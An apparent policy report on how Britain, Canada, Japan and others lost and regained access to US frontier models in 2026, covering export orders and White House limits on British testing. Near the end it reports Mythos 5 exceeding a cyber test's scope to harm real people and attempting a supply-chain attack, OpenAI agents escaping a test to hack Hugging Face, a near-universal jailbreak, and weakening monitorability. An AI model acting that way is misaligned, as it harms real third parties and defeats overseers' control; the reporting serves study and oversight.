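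Britain and Canada have committed to exchanging information regularly, but they are only considering joint tests and staff exchanges. The 2024 memorandum with the United States used equally tentative language about staff exchanges but firmer language about joint testing.

The table compares the four agreements whose terms are clearest. The columns for 2024 and 2026 rely on official summaries.

| | US–UK, 2024 | US–UK, 2025 | US–Japan, 2025 | UK–Canada, 2026 |
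|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Information about models | Share across all activities, within laws and contracts | Improve understanding of advanced capabilities | Improve understanding, to drive adoption | Regular exchanges on capabilities and risks |
| Joint tests | At least one, on a public model | No mention | No mention | To be explored |
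| Staff exchanges | To be explored | Planned | No mention | To be explored |
| Standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Depends on trade progress | No mention | Yes | No | No mention |
| Subjects besides AI | None | Nuclear, fusion, quantum, 6G and others | Quantum, fusion, space, medicines and others | None |

Risk is an explicit subject in the first and last columns. Under the American deals of 2025, the institutes are to measure AI and help people adopt it securely. This matches the June 2025 change in CAISI's mandate and is the clearest sign of that change in any agreement with an ally.

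### What the partnership can and cannot give Canada

Canada could gain most from unpublished British findings. If the UK institute sent its biology results to Ottawa through intelligence channels, for example, Canadian officials would learn things about American models that no published report contains. They could also ask the people who ran the tests follow-up questions. This information would still be second-hand, but much better than a summary on a website.

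The two institutes can test open-weight models together without anyone's permission. They could run the same test separately and compare scores, as the institutes in the Llama 3.1 pilot did. Canada would contribute its strong AI research community. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, the Canadian institute was already working on how to assess AI systems' risks and make the systems safer. If the staff exchanges go ahead, Canadians could also learn in London how to build something like "The Last Ones", and they would keep that skill even if the partnership ended.

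Neither the UK nor Canada can give the other an unreleased American model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company, and the other leading developers are based in the United States. A Canadian would presumably need Anthropic's consent to join a British test of a new Claude model. A British official might also need it to send the detailed results to Ottawa, because the contracts that limited sharing in 2024 remain in place.

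Sharing through Five Eyes channels is limited by the custom that intelligence services ask the country that supplied information before passing it on. Britain can decide what to do with its own test results, subject to its contracts. But if CAISI told Britain in confidence what it had found in a classified test, Britain would probably need American permission to tell Canada. These channels are a good way to keep secrets from the public and from adversaries, but because the United States is also a member of the Five Eyes, they are less clearly a way to become independent of Washington.

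Canada does get a second source of information, which American trade negotiators cannot suspend by pausing a technology deal. Unlike CAISI, British officials also have no duty to resist foreign regulation of American models. If CAISI says nothing about a model that the British have tested, Canada may still learn what the model can do.

Australia made a similar arrangement in May 2026, when it signed a memorandum with Britain. The two countries aim to share information on new AI capabilities and risks and do joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia was still setting up its own institute at the time, so Britain would at first have to supply most of the information. These agreements make Britain a hub for countries that cannot test closed American models themselves.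 They also increase the damage that a single US government decision could do, because if Britain lost its access to new models, Canada and Australia would lose their second source at the same time.

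## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners of every nationality from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. It withdrew the order after 18 days.

Losing the use of a model is different from losing information about it. A bank in Osaka might want to use Mythos 5 to find flaws in its software before criminals do. The Japanese government also wants to know how the model could help criminals and how well its safeguards work. Testers have to use a model to learn about it, so the two losses overlap, but a government that loses access keeps what it has already learned.

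### A voluntary review and two new models

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of AI companies' most capable models. A developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials would choose together.

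The order gave most of the work to the security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified cyber tests to decide which models are capable enough to count. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the review and must consult several officials, including NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out that Trump could have given CAISI the central role but instead spread the testing among several agencies.

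The order doesn't mention allies. An allied institute might qualify as a trusted partner, but American officials would still see the model first. The nondisclosure terms that protect the developer could also stop those officials from telling an ally what they found.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days later, Commerce demanded a licence under a different law. The demand did not formally conflict with the order, because Trump's statement applied only to that part of it, but an allied official who read the order in early June would have had little reason to expect a ban.

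Meanwhile, Anthropic was offering its earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to more foreign organisations through Project Glasswing. This programme gives selected companies and agencies a powerful model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Japan's finance minister, Katayama Satsuki, announced on 2 June that her government and some Japanese banks now had access. *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), a transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency, shows that the US Treasury had arranged this with her ministry. Canada's cyber defence agency also had access to Anthropic's most advanced model before the ban, according to Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor. These bodies wanted the model mainly for defence, but anyone who uses it to test their own network also learns how well it can break into systems.

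On 9 June Anthropic released the two models, which are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available to everyone. Its filters screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the cyber filters on Mythos 5 and released it only to Glasswing partners. It planned to admit more partners "in consultation with the US government".

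The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. In a brief first attempt, it made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would let a user use the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reported this in its launch post and said that other outside testers had found no universal jailbreak. Britain therefore had first-hand evidence about the safeguards before they became the subject of an American order.

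### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

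Anthropic would have to apply, "until further notice", for an individual licence before restoring a foreigner's access, or face criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported these terms from a copy seen by Bloomberg.

The government issued the order after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration considered the problem serious, while Anthropic thought it was minor. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported the account that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave that weekend. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they issued the order reluctantly when he refused. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the government had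 given it only verbal evidence.

### Export law and a model in the cloud

Export controls usually work through published rules, which a company checks to see whether its product, its customer or the customer's country requires a licence. Commerce can also send a single company a private letter, known to lawyers as an "is informed" letter, saying that it now needs a licence for exports that previously needed none. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China, sometimes before publishing a wider restriction. An allied government has no right to see the letter, even if its own testers lose access because of it.

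The law firm Mayer Brown set out Lutnick's two legal grounds in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

2. A Commerce regulation allows the department to demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

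The letter was new in treating remote use of a model as an export. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs in a data centre and sends only the answer to Toronto. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had concluded that using software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies had relied on those opinions ever since. Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

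The practical argument for Commerce's position is that a foreign spy who can get working attacks from a model has little need for a copy of it, so a rule that covers only copies would miss much of the danger. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but did not think this settled whether existing law covered remote access. A customer with employees in Canada had already sued to overturn the order.

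The ban also applied to foreigners living in the United States, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A British engineer in Anthropic's offices therefore needed the same permission as a customer in London.

### No exemption for allies

The second legal ground concerns countries such as China and Russia. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) describes a letter, which Reuters obtained, that cited the risk from those countries' military intelligence services. Yet Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner in every country. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so widely.

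Britain asked for an exemption over the following weekend. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited a Telegraph source who said there was "zero chance" of special treatment. It also said that officials expected any relaxation to apply globally. A New York Post report, reposted by Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), quoted an unnamed official who called an exemption for even a G7 ally "completely illogical".

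The official presumably reasoned that if someone can get past the safeguards, a Chinese intelligence officer could do it from an account in London as easily as from anywhere else. American officials were already worried about access through allied countries. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described their concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

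But this is an argument for checking each organisation, which Commerce was able to do. Two weeks later it cleared more than 100 American institutions by name, along with their foreign employees. It could have cleared the UK AI Security Institute or Canada's cyber defence agency at the same time.

At the G7 summit in Evian, representatives of several member countries raised the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme with Lutnick to give allied countries or companies access to the best American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The scheme would have made access more predictable, but would not necessarily have given allies a right to American test results or a warning before the next ban.

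### What allied governments knew

The ban prompted the House of Lords debate of 16 June, in which the minister confirmed the British tests of both models. She also said that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre had advised British companies and regulators on how to respond, since basic precautions limit much of what such models can do. The advice did not depend on the models being back online.

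The minister said much less about American policy. One peer asked whether the government had sought confirmation that Washington would lift the ban if Anthropic fixed the problem. According to Hansard, she repeated that Britain was in touch with Washington and said it was "not for me" to discuss American export decisions. She may have known more than she could say, but Parliament learned that Britain had tested the models without learning why they had become unavailable or what would restore access.

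The ban could also have interrupted the British tests. The British institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short time, and the obvious next step was to try to complete it. Under the letter's terms, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let foreign testers continue. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries need in a shared crisis. No public record shows whether the British institute lost access, or for how long.

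Japan's problem was almost entirely a lack of information. Katayama answered questions about the ban on the day of the Lords debate, in the Japanese Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). She did not think a pause in Japan's own testing was necessarily a major issue, because Japan was still setting up its test environment. She was more worried that three days of worldwide release had already increased the risk to Japan. The Americans had not yet provided a "precise and official explanation" or a definitive assessment of that risk, so she had to plan for the worst.

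Katayama asked for most-favoured treatment, a trade term for terms as good as any other country gets, if Washington controlled what information came out. She also saw an opportunity to press the matter with OpenAI's chief technology officer, who was in Japan. Her finance ministry had a good channel to the US Treasury, which had delivered access to Mythos Preview two weeks earlier. But Commerce had issued the ban, and the Treasury channel evidently did not get her an explanation for the loss of the next model.

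Other governments spoke mainly about losing the use of the models.

- Canada. Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and said that countries should diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Geist wanted Canada to seek legal assurances that its companies would face the same security requirements as American ones, or failing that, a place ahead of other allies.

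- European Union. The European Commission began examining the practical effects and said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, as reported in Reuters' *EU assesses impact of US AI restrictions on Anthropic models* (2026). Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to Newman (2026), in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*.

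- India. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, said that India was still seeking a place in Glasswing but could not wait for one. As Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reported, the ministry was testing critical code with other models that Krishnan considered 60–70% as capable as Mythos. Since India had no access to Mythos, the estimate presumably relied on other people's tests.

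The EU's case shows how hard it was to establish who had lost what. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) first describes the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as in talks about access, and later lists it among the bodies that the ban cut off. Chatham House says that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June and that the EU lost it days later. If ENISA had only an offer, it lost a future source of information, whereas it would have kept some results if it had already started testing.

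American legislators also lacked basic facts. On 18 June four members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask who had done the technical evaluation, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the ban (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). But Congress, unlike a foreign parliament, can hold hearings and demand documents from an American agency.

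### Access returns in two stages

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to the institutions on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". The letter left the ban on Fable 5 in place.

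Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. The approval came four weeks after Trump promised that his review would not create a licensing system.

The end of the ban did not give everyone the same access.

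| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to bring back international partners. In early July Gupta reported that India had regained Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, and attributed this to export restrictions that the US had kept. Anthropic's statement that the controls on both models had ended is better evidence of their legal status than Gupta's report. Whether the controls had legally ended made no practical difference to an Indian official, because access to Mythos 5 still depended on the American government.

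An EU spokesperson said the bloc was also waiting for Mythos, which it hoped to get through Glasswing, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Axios added that Commerce could still withdraw access to Anthropic's models whenever it chose. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that Christopher Padilla, who had run export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the ban but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

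### CAISI's test and Anthropic's promises

CAISI and the export officials both work for Lutnick. In June, he imposed the ban under export law, while CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, including the filter that Anthropic trained in response to Amazon's report. There is no public evidence that CAISI recommended the ban or had the power to end it.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for Commerce, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick banned the model, and the department's own testers apparently thought highly of them. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, so the testers' view is compatible with the ban. The quoted phrase is also Anthropic's summary of that view, and the company had good reason to make it flattering.

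CAISI did not publish the test. Allied governments had only two words of praise from CAISI, as reported by Anthropic, with no method, score or description of what CAISI had tried. If the British institute had its own results on the old safeguards, it could judge whether the praise was fair, but it would have had to run more tests to assess the new filter. The Japanese and Canadian governments had to rely on Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion.

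Anthropic published more about its safeguards after the ban than it had at the launch. It explained how it sets its filters to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. Allies could read all of this. A common scale might help them next time, since a government could ask Washington for a jailbreak's rating without asking for the dangerous details.

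Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government, some of which extended work it was already doing.

1. Early access. Anthropic will give "designated government partners" expanded access to important new models and their safeguards before a broad release. Its own staff will help the government's evaluators.

2. Quick warnings. It will notify "appropriate government counterparts" about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for testing. The government will also get its threat intelligence reports before the public does.

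3. Resources for research. Anthropic will set up dedicated teams for joint work and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.

4. A common standard. It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

None of these commitments provides for allies. The "government partners" and "counterparts" appear in a section about working with the US government, and Anthropic's only reference to other countries is a hope that the arrangement could be the beginnings of a template for global coordination. The commitments don't stop Anthropic from making similar promises to Britain or keeping the ones it has already made, but they widen the gap between when American and allied officials learn about misuse. When Anthropic discovers that criminals are misusing Claude, American officials will read its report before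 publication, while an ally without its own arrangement will have to wait for the public version or for US officials to pass on the information.

### From one ban to a list of approved partners

By then the administration had started to restrict another company's model without an export order. In late June the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

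OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on those terms on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* described the government's role more mildly, saying that the company had limited the release at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. It also said that OpenAI planned a wider release within weeks. The company objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*).

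For allies, an informal request is in some ways worse than an export order. Lutnick's letter cited a legal basis, which a customer could challenge in court and a foreign government could argue about. OpenAI's model was late for customers abroad because two White House offices had informally asked for a delay, and allied testing institutes don't normally deal with those offices.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities. Trump had called for such a body in his June order. CNBC then reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* includes the White House's reply that the government does not "provide approvals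 for AI releases" and that participation is "voluntary".

The reply doesn't quite contradict the report. A government could leave a model's release to its developer and still decide who gets early access. "Voluntary" also accurately describes Trump's June order, but Anthropic and OpenAI had just seen Commerce shut down two models over a weekend. A company in that position might agree to a request it could legally refuse. Even so, the claim that approval had become mandatory rests on anonymous sources, and the White House denied giving approvals for releases.

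If CNBC's sources were right, a foreign hospital or bank would need consent from both Washington and the developer to use the most capable models early. It is less clear whether a foreign institute would need the same consent just to test them. Glasswing and Daybreak are programmes for defending software, and the British institute had its own arrangements with the developers. An ally without such arrangements has more to lose, because using a model through Glasswing may be its only chance to see for itself what the model can do.

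Gold Eagle could also affect who learns about software vulnerabilities and when. Suppose an American company uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in software that hospitals run in both Ohio and Ontario. The clearinghouse is supposed to confirm such flaws and help distribute the repairs, so Canadian hospitals would benefit once a repair was public. Until then, the Americans in the clearinghouse would know about the flaw, but Trump's order leaves open whether anyone must tell the Canadians.

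The EU was still waiting for access after the summer. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, citing Bloomberg, reported that ENISA also had no access to Mythos 5.1, the next version of the model.

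## The September 2026 request to keep new models from British testers

The UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision.

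Britain appears to have been the only foreign government that regularly tested American models before their public release. The request therefore threatened the best first-hand information any ally had.

### From Mythos 5.1 to the reported reversal

Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, only to approved organisations in Project Glasswing. The Financial Times then reported that the company had declined to submit the model to the British institute, although similar American organisations had access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

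Politico's story suggested that the White House was involved in what had at first looked like the company's own decision. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

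There is less evidence for the reversal. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), also from Reuters, relies on the Telegraph for its claim that developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
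|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only | Anthropic's announcement |
| By 9 September | News breaks that the British institute did not test it | The Financial Times; the institute's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| 24 September | News breaks of the White House request | Two anonymous sources, including a senior US official |
| 25 September | Britain confirms the news | One anonymous British official |
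| 11 October | News breaks that the US has dropped the request | The Telegraph, without confirmation from the companies or Trump's representatives |

Only the first two rows rest on documents or named people. The request is still fairly well established, because officials of both governments confirmed it and the American official defended it. The evidence for the reversal comes from one newspaper, and the terms of the reversal are unknown. The administration might have withdrawn the request completely, or it might still expect its own testers to go first.

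Anthropic's announcement suggests that the White House's request explains what happened with Mythos 5.1. The company said it was working with the US government to offer the model to more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible", which implies that it did not feel free to choose those partners alone. Anthropic also had good reason to agree to an informal request after the June export order. But the reports don't give the date of the request, so it may not be the explanation.

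It is also unclear which models the request covered. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) took the request to include Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But the companies launched all three on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, and Stan's account of that story mentions only new models in general. If Kelly is right, British testers missed the chance to report flaws before the launch, though they could presumably use the released versions afterwards like any other customer.

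### The office that asked

The Office of the National Cyber Director had been involved in model releases for months before the September request. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) reports that on 19 May the office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the planned executive order, under which intelligence and other agencies would review advanced models. In June, it and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The September request extended these limits on access from customers to a foreign government's testers.

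None of these accounts of the September request describes CAISI as taking part, though it may have had an indirect role. Someone in the US government had to run the tests that the British were supposed to wait for, and CAISI had agreements with both companies to do such work. But Trump's June order had given security agencies the main role in reviewing models, so the testers could equally have come from the National Security Agency.

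Sean Cairncross, who heads the Office of the National Cyber Director, may also have helped run CAISI, if he accepted Lutnick's reported invitation to co-manage it.

Even so, the June 2025 reform is hard to blame for the request. The six tasks Lutnick gave CAISI do not include deciding which foreigners may test a model. Cairncross's office did not need CAISI's mandate to contact two companies, so it could have made the same request even if the US AI Safety Institute had kept its name and original tasks.

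The reform might have mattered indirectly. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute publicly promised to work closely with its British partner, and an official there who wanted to defend British access could have quoted that promise. CAISI's officials had no similar promise to cite to the White House. It is not known whether any of them objected to the request or heard about it in advance.

CAISI could also have softened the effect by telling the British what American testers had found. Second-hand information would have been better than none, and the two institutes had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 only two months earlier. The reports do not mention CAISI briefing the British on Mythos 5.1.

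### Securing American systems first

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. There is a reasonable argument for this. A model that is very good at finding software flaws helps defenders most if they can use it before attackers have anything similar. Giving more organisations access also increases the risk of a leak or theft.

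But the argument is much stronger for customers than for testers. A foreign bank with Mythos 5.1 could search any software for flaws, and its staff might include people the US government has never vetted. The British institute is part of an allied government and had tested earlier American models with their safeguards off. In the published remarks, the official did not explain how another British test would endanger American systems.

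Giving American defenders a head start also leaves British organisations that run the same software exposed for longer, and British officials can't prepare as well when they don't know how serious the danger is. In April, ministers used the institute's tests of Mythos Preview to warn business leaders, but they had no such results for Mythos 5.1.

The immediate danger to Britain was probably smaller this time, because Anthropic had given the model only to selected American organisations and criminals couldn't subscribe to it. British officials still had reason to want the test results, since open-weight models had recently taken only four to seven months to match the cyber abilities of the best closed models.

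Allied testers may lose little by getting a model after American officials do, provided that the developer waits long enough before release. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and American officials use the full 30 days that Trump's June order allows them. The British would then have about two weeks to test it before a mid-April release, but almost no time before a release on 1 April. In the case of Mythos 5.1, the British had apparently still not received the model on 25 September, more than three weeks after its release.

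### Was this the policy for every new model?

The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to accept as it stands, because the British institute tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before Anthropic released them in June.

The official might reply that American testers had gone first, in which case the British tests would not contradict the policy. But Trump had ordered the review of new models only a week before that release, and his officials had not yet worked out the details. No one publicly suggested that the British had to wait in the joint tests of 2024.

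If there was such a policy, it was therefore probably only a few months old. It could have started with the voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August, which would explain why Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the British missed. The text of the framework might confirm or rule this out, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House planned to share the details only with a select group of companies. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have known more than the British government about the rules for sharing models with Britain.

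More charitably, the official could have meant only that the US government reviews every new frontier model, not that foreign testers always have to wait for that review to finish. This reading would be closer to the public record, but it would not justify the request, because American officials can review a model while the British test it.

### The July incident in the institute's own tests

In July, soon after Commerce lifted its export ban, the British institute was testing a version of Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its generally released models. Other foreign organisations were still waiting for the model at the start of that month. Whatever policy existed had not yet much reduced the institute's access.

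In one of those tests, the institute gave Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on, as it normally did for cyber tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default.

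Mythos 5 also attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust. To find out why, researchers working with the institute built simulated copies of the original test and examined the model's reasoning (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 frequently concluded that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

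Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model seems to believe nothing is real. An ally could not have learned this from a single score on a hacking test. The researchers needed to run the model repeatedly, change the conditions and read its reasoning. The September request would have delayed this kind of work on newer models.

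No account of the request gives the July incident as a reason for it. Deccan Chronicle's Reuters report mentions, but only as background, that the White House was weighing cybersecurity risks after a series of incidents. American developers had incidents of their own that summer. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the website from which CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2. The senior official's stated reason, the security of American systems, would apply to any foreign tester.

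Anthropic and the institute each published their own investigation of the July incident on 23 October. They had evidently kept cooperating on a model the British already had, despite the dispute about newer ones.

### Access without a legal right

The institute could not insist on testing Mythos 5.1, because developers give it models voluntarily. Stan reported that Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, acknowledged that it had no access to the model. De Zoete could try to persuade Anthropic, and ministers could appeal to Washington, but neither could cite a law requiring access.

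This weakness predates CAISI. Computer Weekly reported that a committee of British MPs raised concerns in 2024 about reports that the British institute had been unable to test some companies' models before release. The companies had agreed to such tests at the British summit on AI safety in November 2023. The US AI Safety Institute still had its original name then, and the obstacle was developers' reluctance. The arrangement was still voluntary in 2026, so the White House could stop it by asking two companies to withhold their new models from British testers.

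Ministers had twice declined in 2025 to commit to giving the institute legal powers. In July, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, was asked about statutory powers and replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In October, Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer when asked about binding regulatory functions (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

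This approach suits an AI tool that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator can examine it when a hospital wants to use it. It works less well for finding out what a frontier model can do before release, when there are no British users and therefore no point of use. Both ministers referred to "most" AI systems, which leaves room for an exception for frontier models, but neither proposed one.

Pressure for a change was building before Politico published its story. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements. She was concerned about the attack on Hugging Face and did not mention Mythos 5.1.

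On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs another Commons committee, on business and science. Narayan said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any of them or mention the institute's access to models.

Byrne's committee held a hearing on 13 October, two days after the Telegraph reported the reversal. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists policy heads from Anthropic and OpenAI among the witnesses, followed by de Zoete and senior civil servants. MPs asked the companies how they worked with the institute. Byrne afterwards complained about the British government, whose officials had admitted that it "has still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's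 *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

### What the institute still knew in late November

It is not clear whether the UK AI Security Institute tested the next important models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, before their release. Such tests would be the best evidence that the reversal was real. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the institute published on 2 December 2026, bases its findings partly on "our pre-deployment testing", so the institute had not lost all information from such tests. But it could have done some or all of that testing before September.

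The findings concern how easily a monitor, typically another AI model, can catch a misbehaving agent. The institute reported that several of the properties that make this possible were weakening. It can find such a trend only by comparing successive models, so a missing model leaves a gap even if access returns later.

On 29 November, de Zoete and the other director, Nate Burnikell, warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham's office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026), and he read two passages from it to a committee of MPs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript.

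The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". They were highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They also believed, again with high uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Current safety methods had "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

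The letter is evidence that the institute knew enough to advise a prime minister on a serious question. It is weaker evidence that the institute had access to any particular model. The passages that Burnham read out contain no test scores or model names, and they could be based on earlier tests, conversations with developers or published research.

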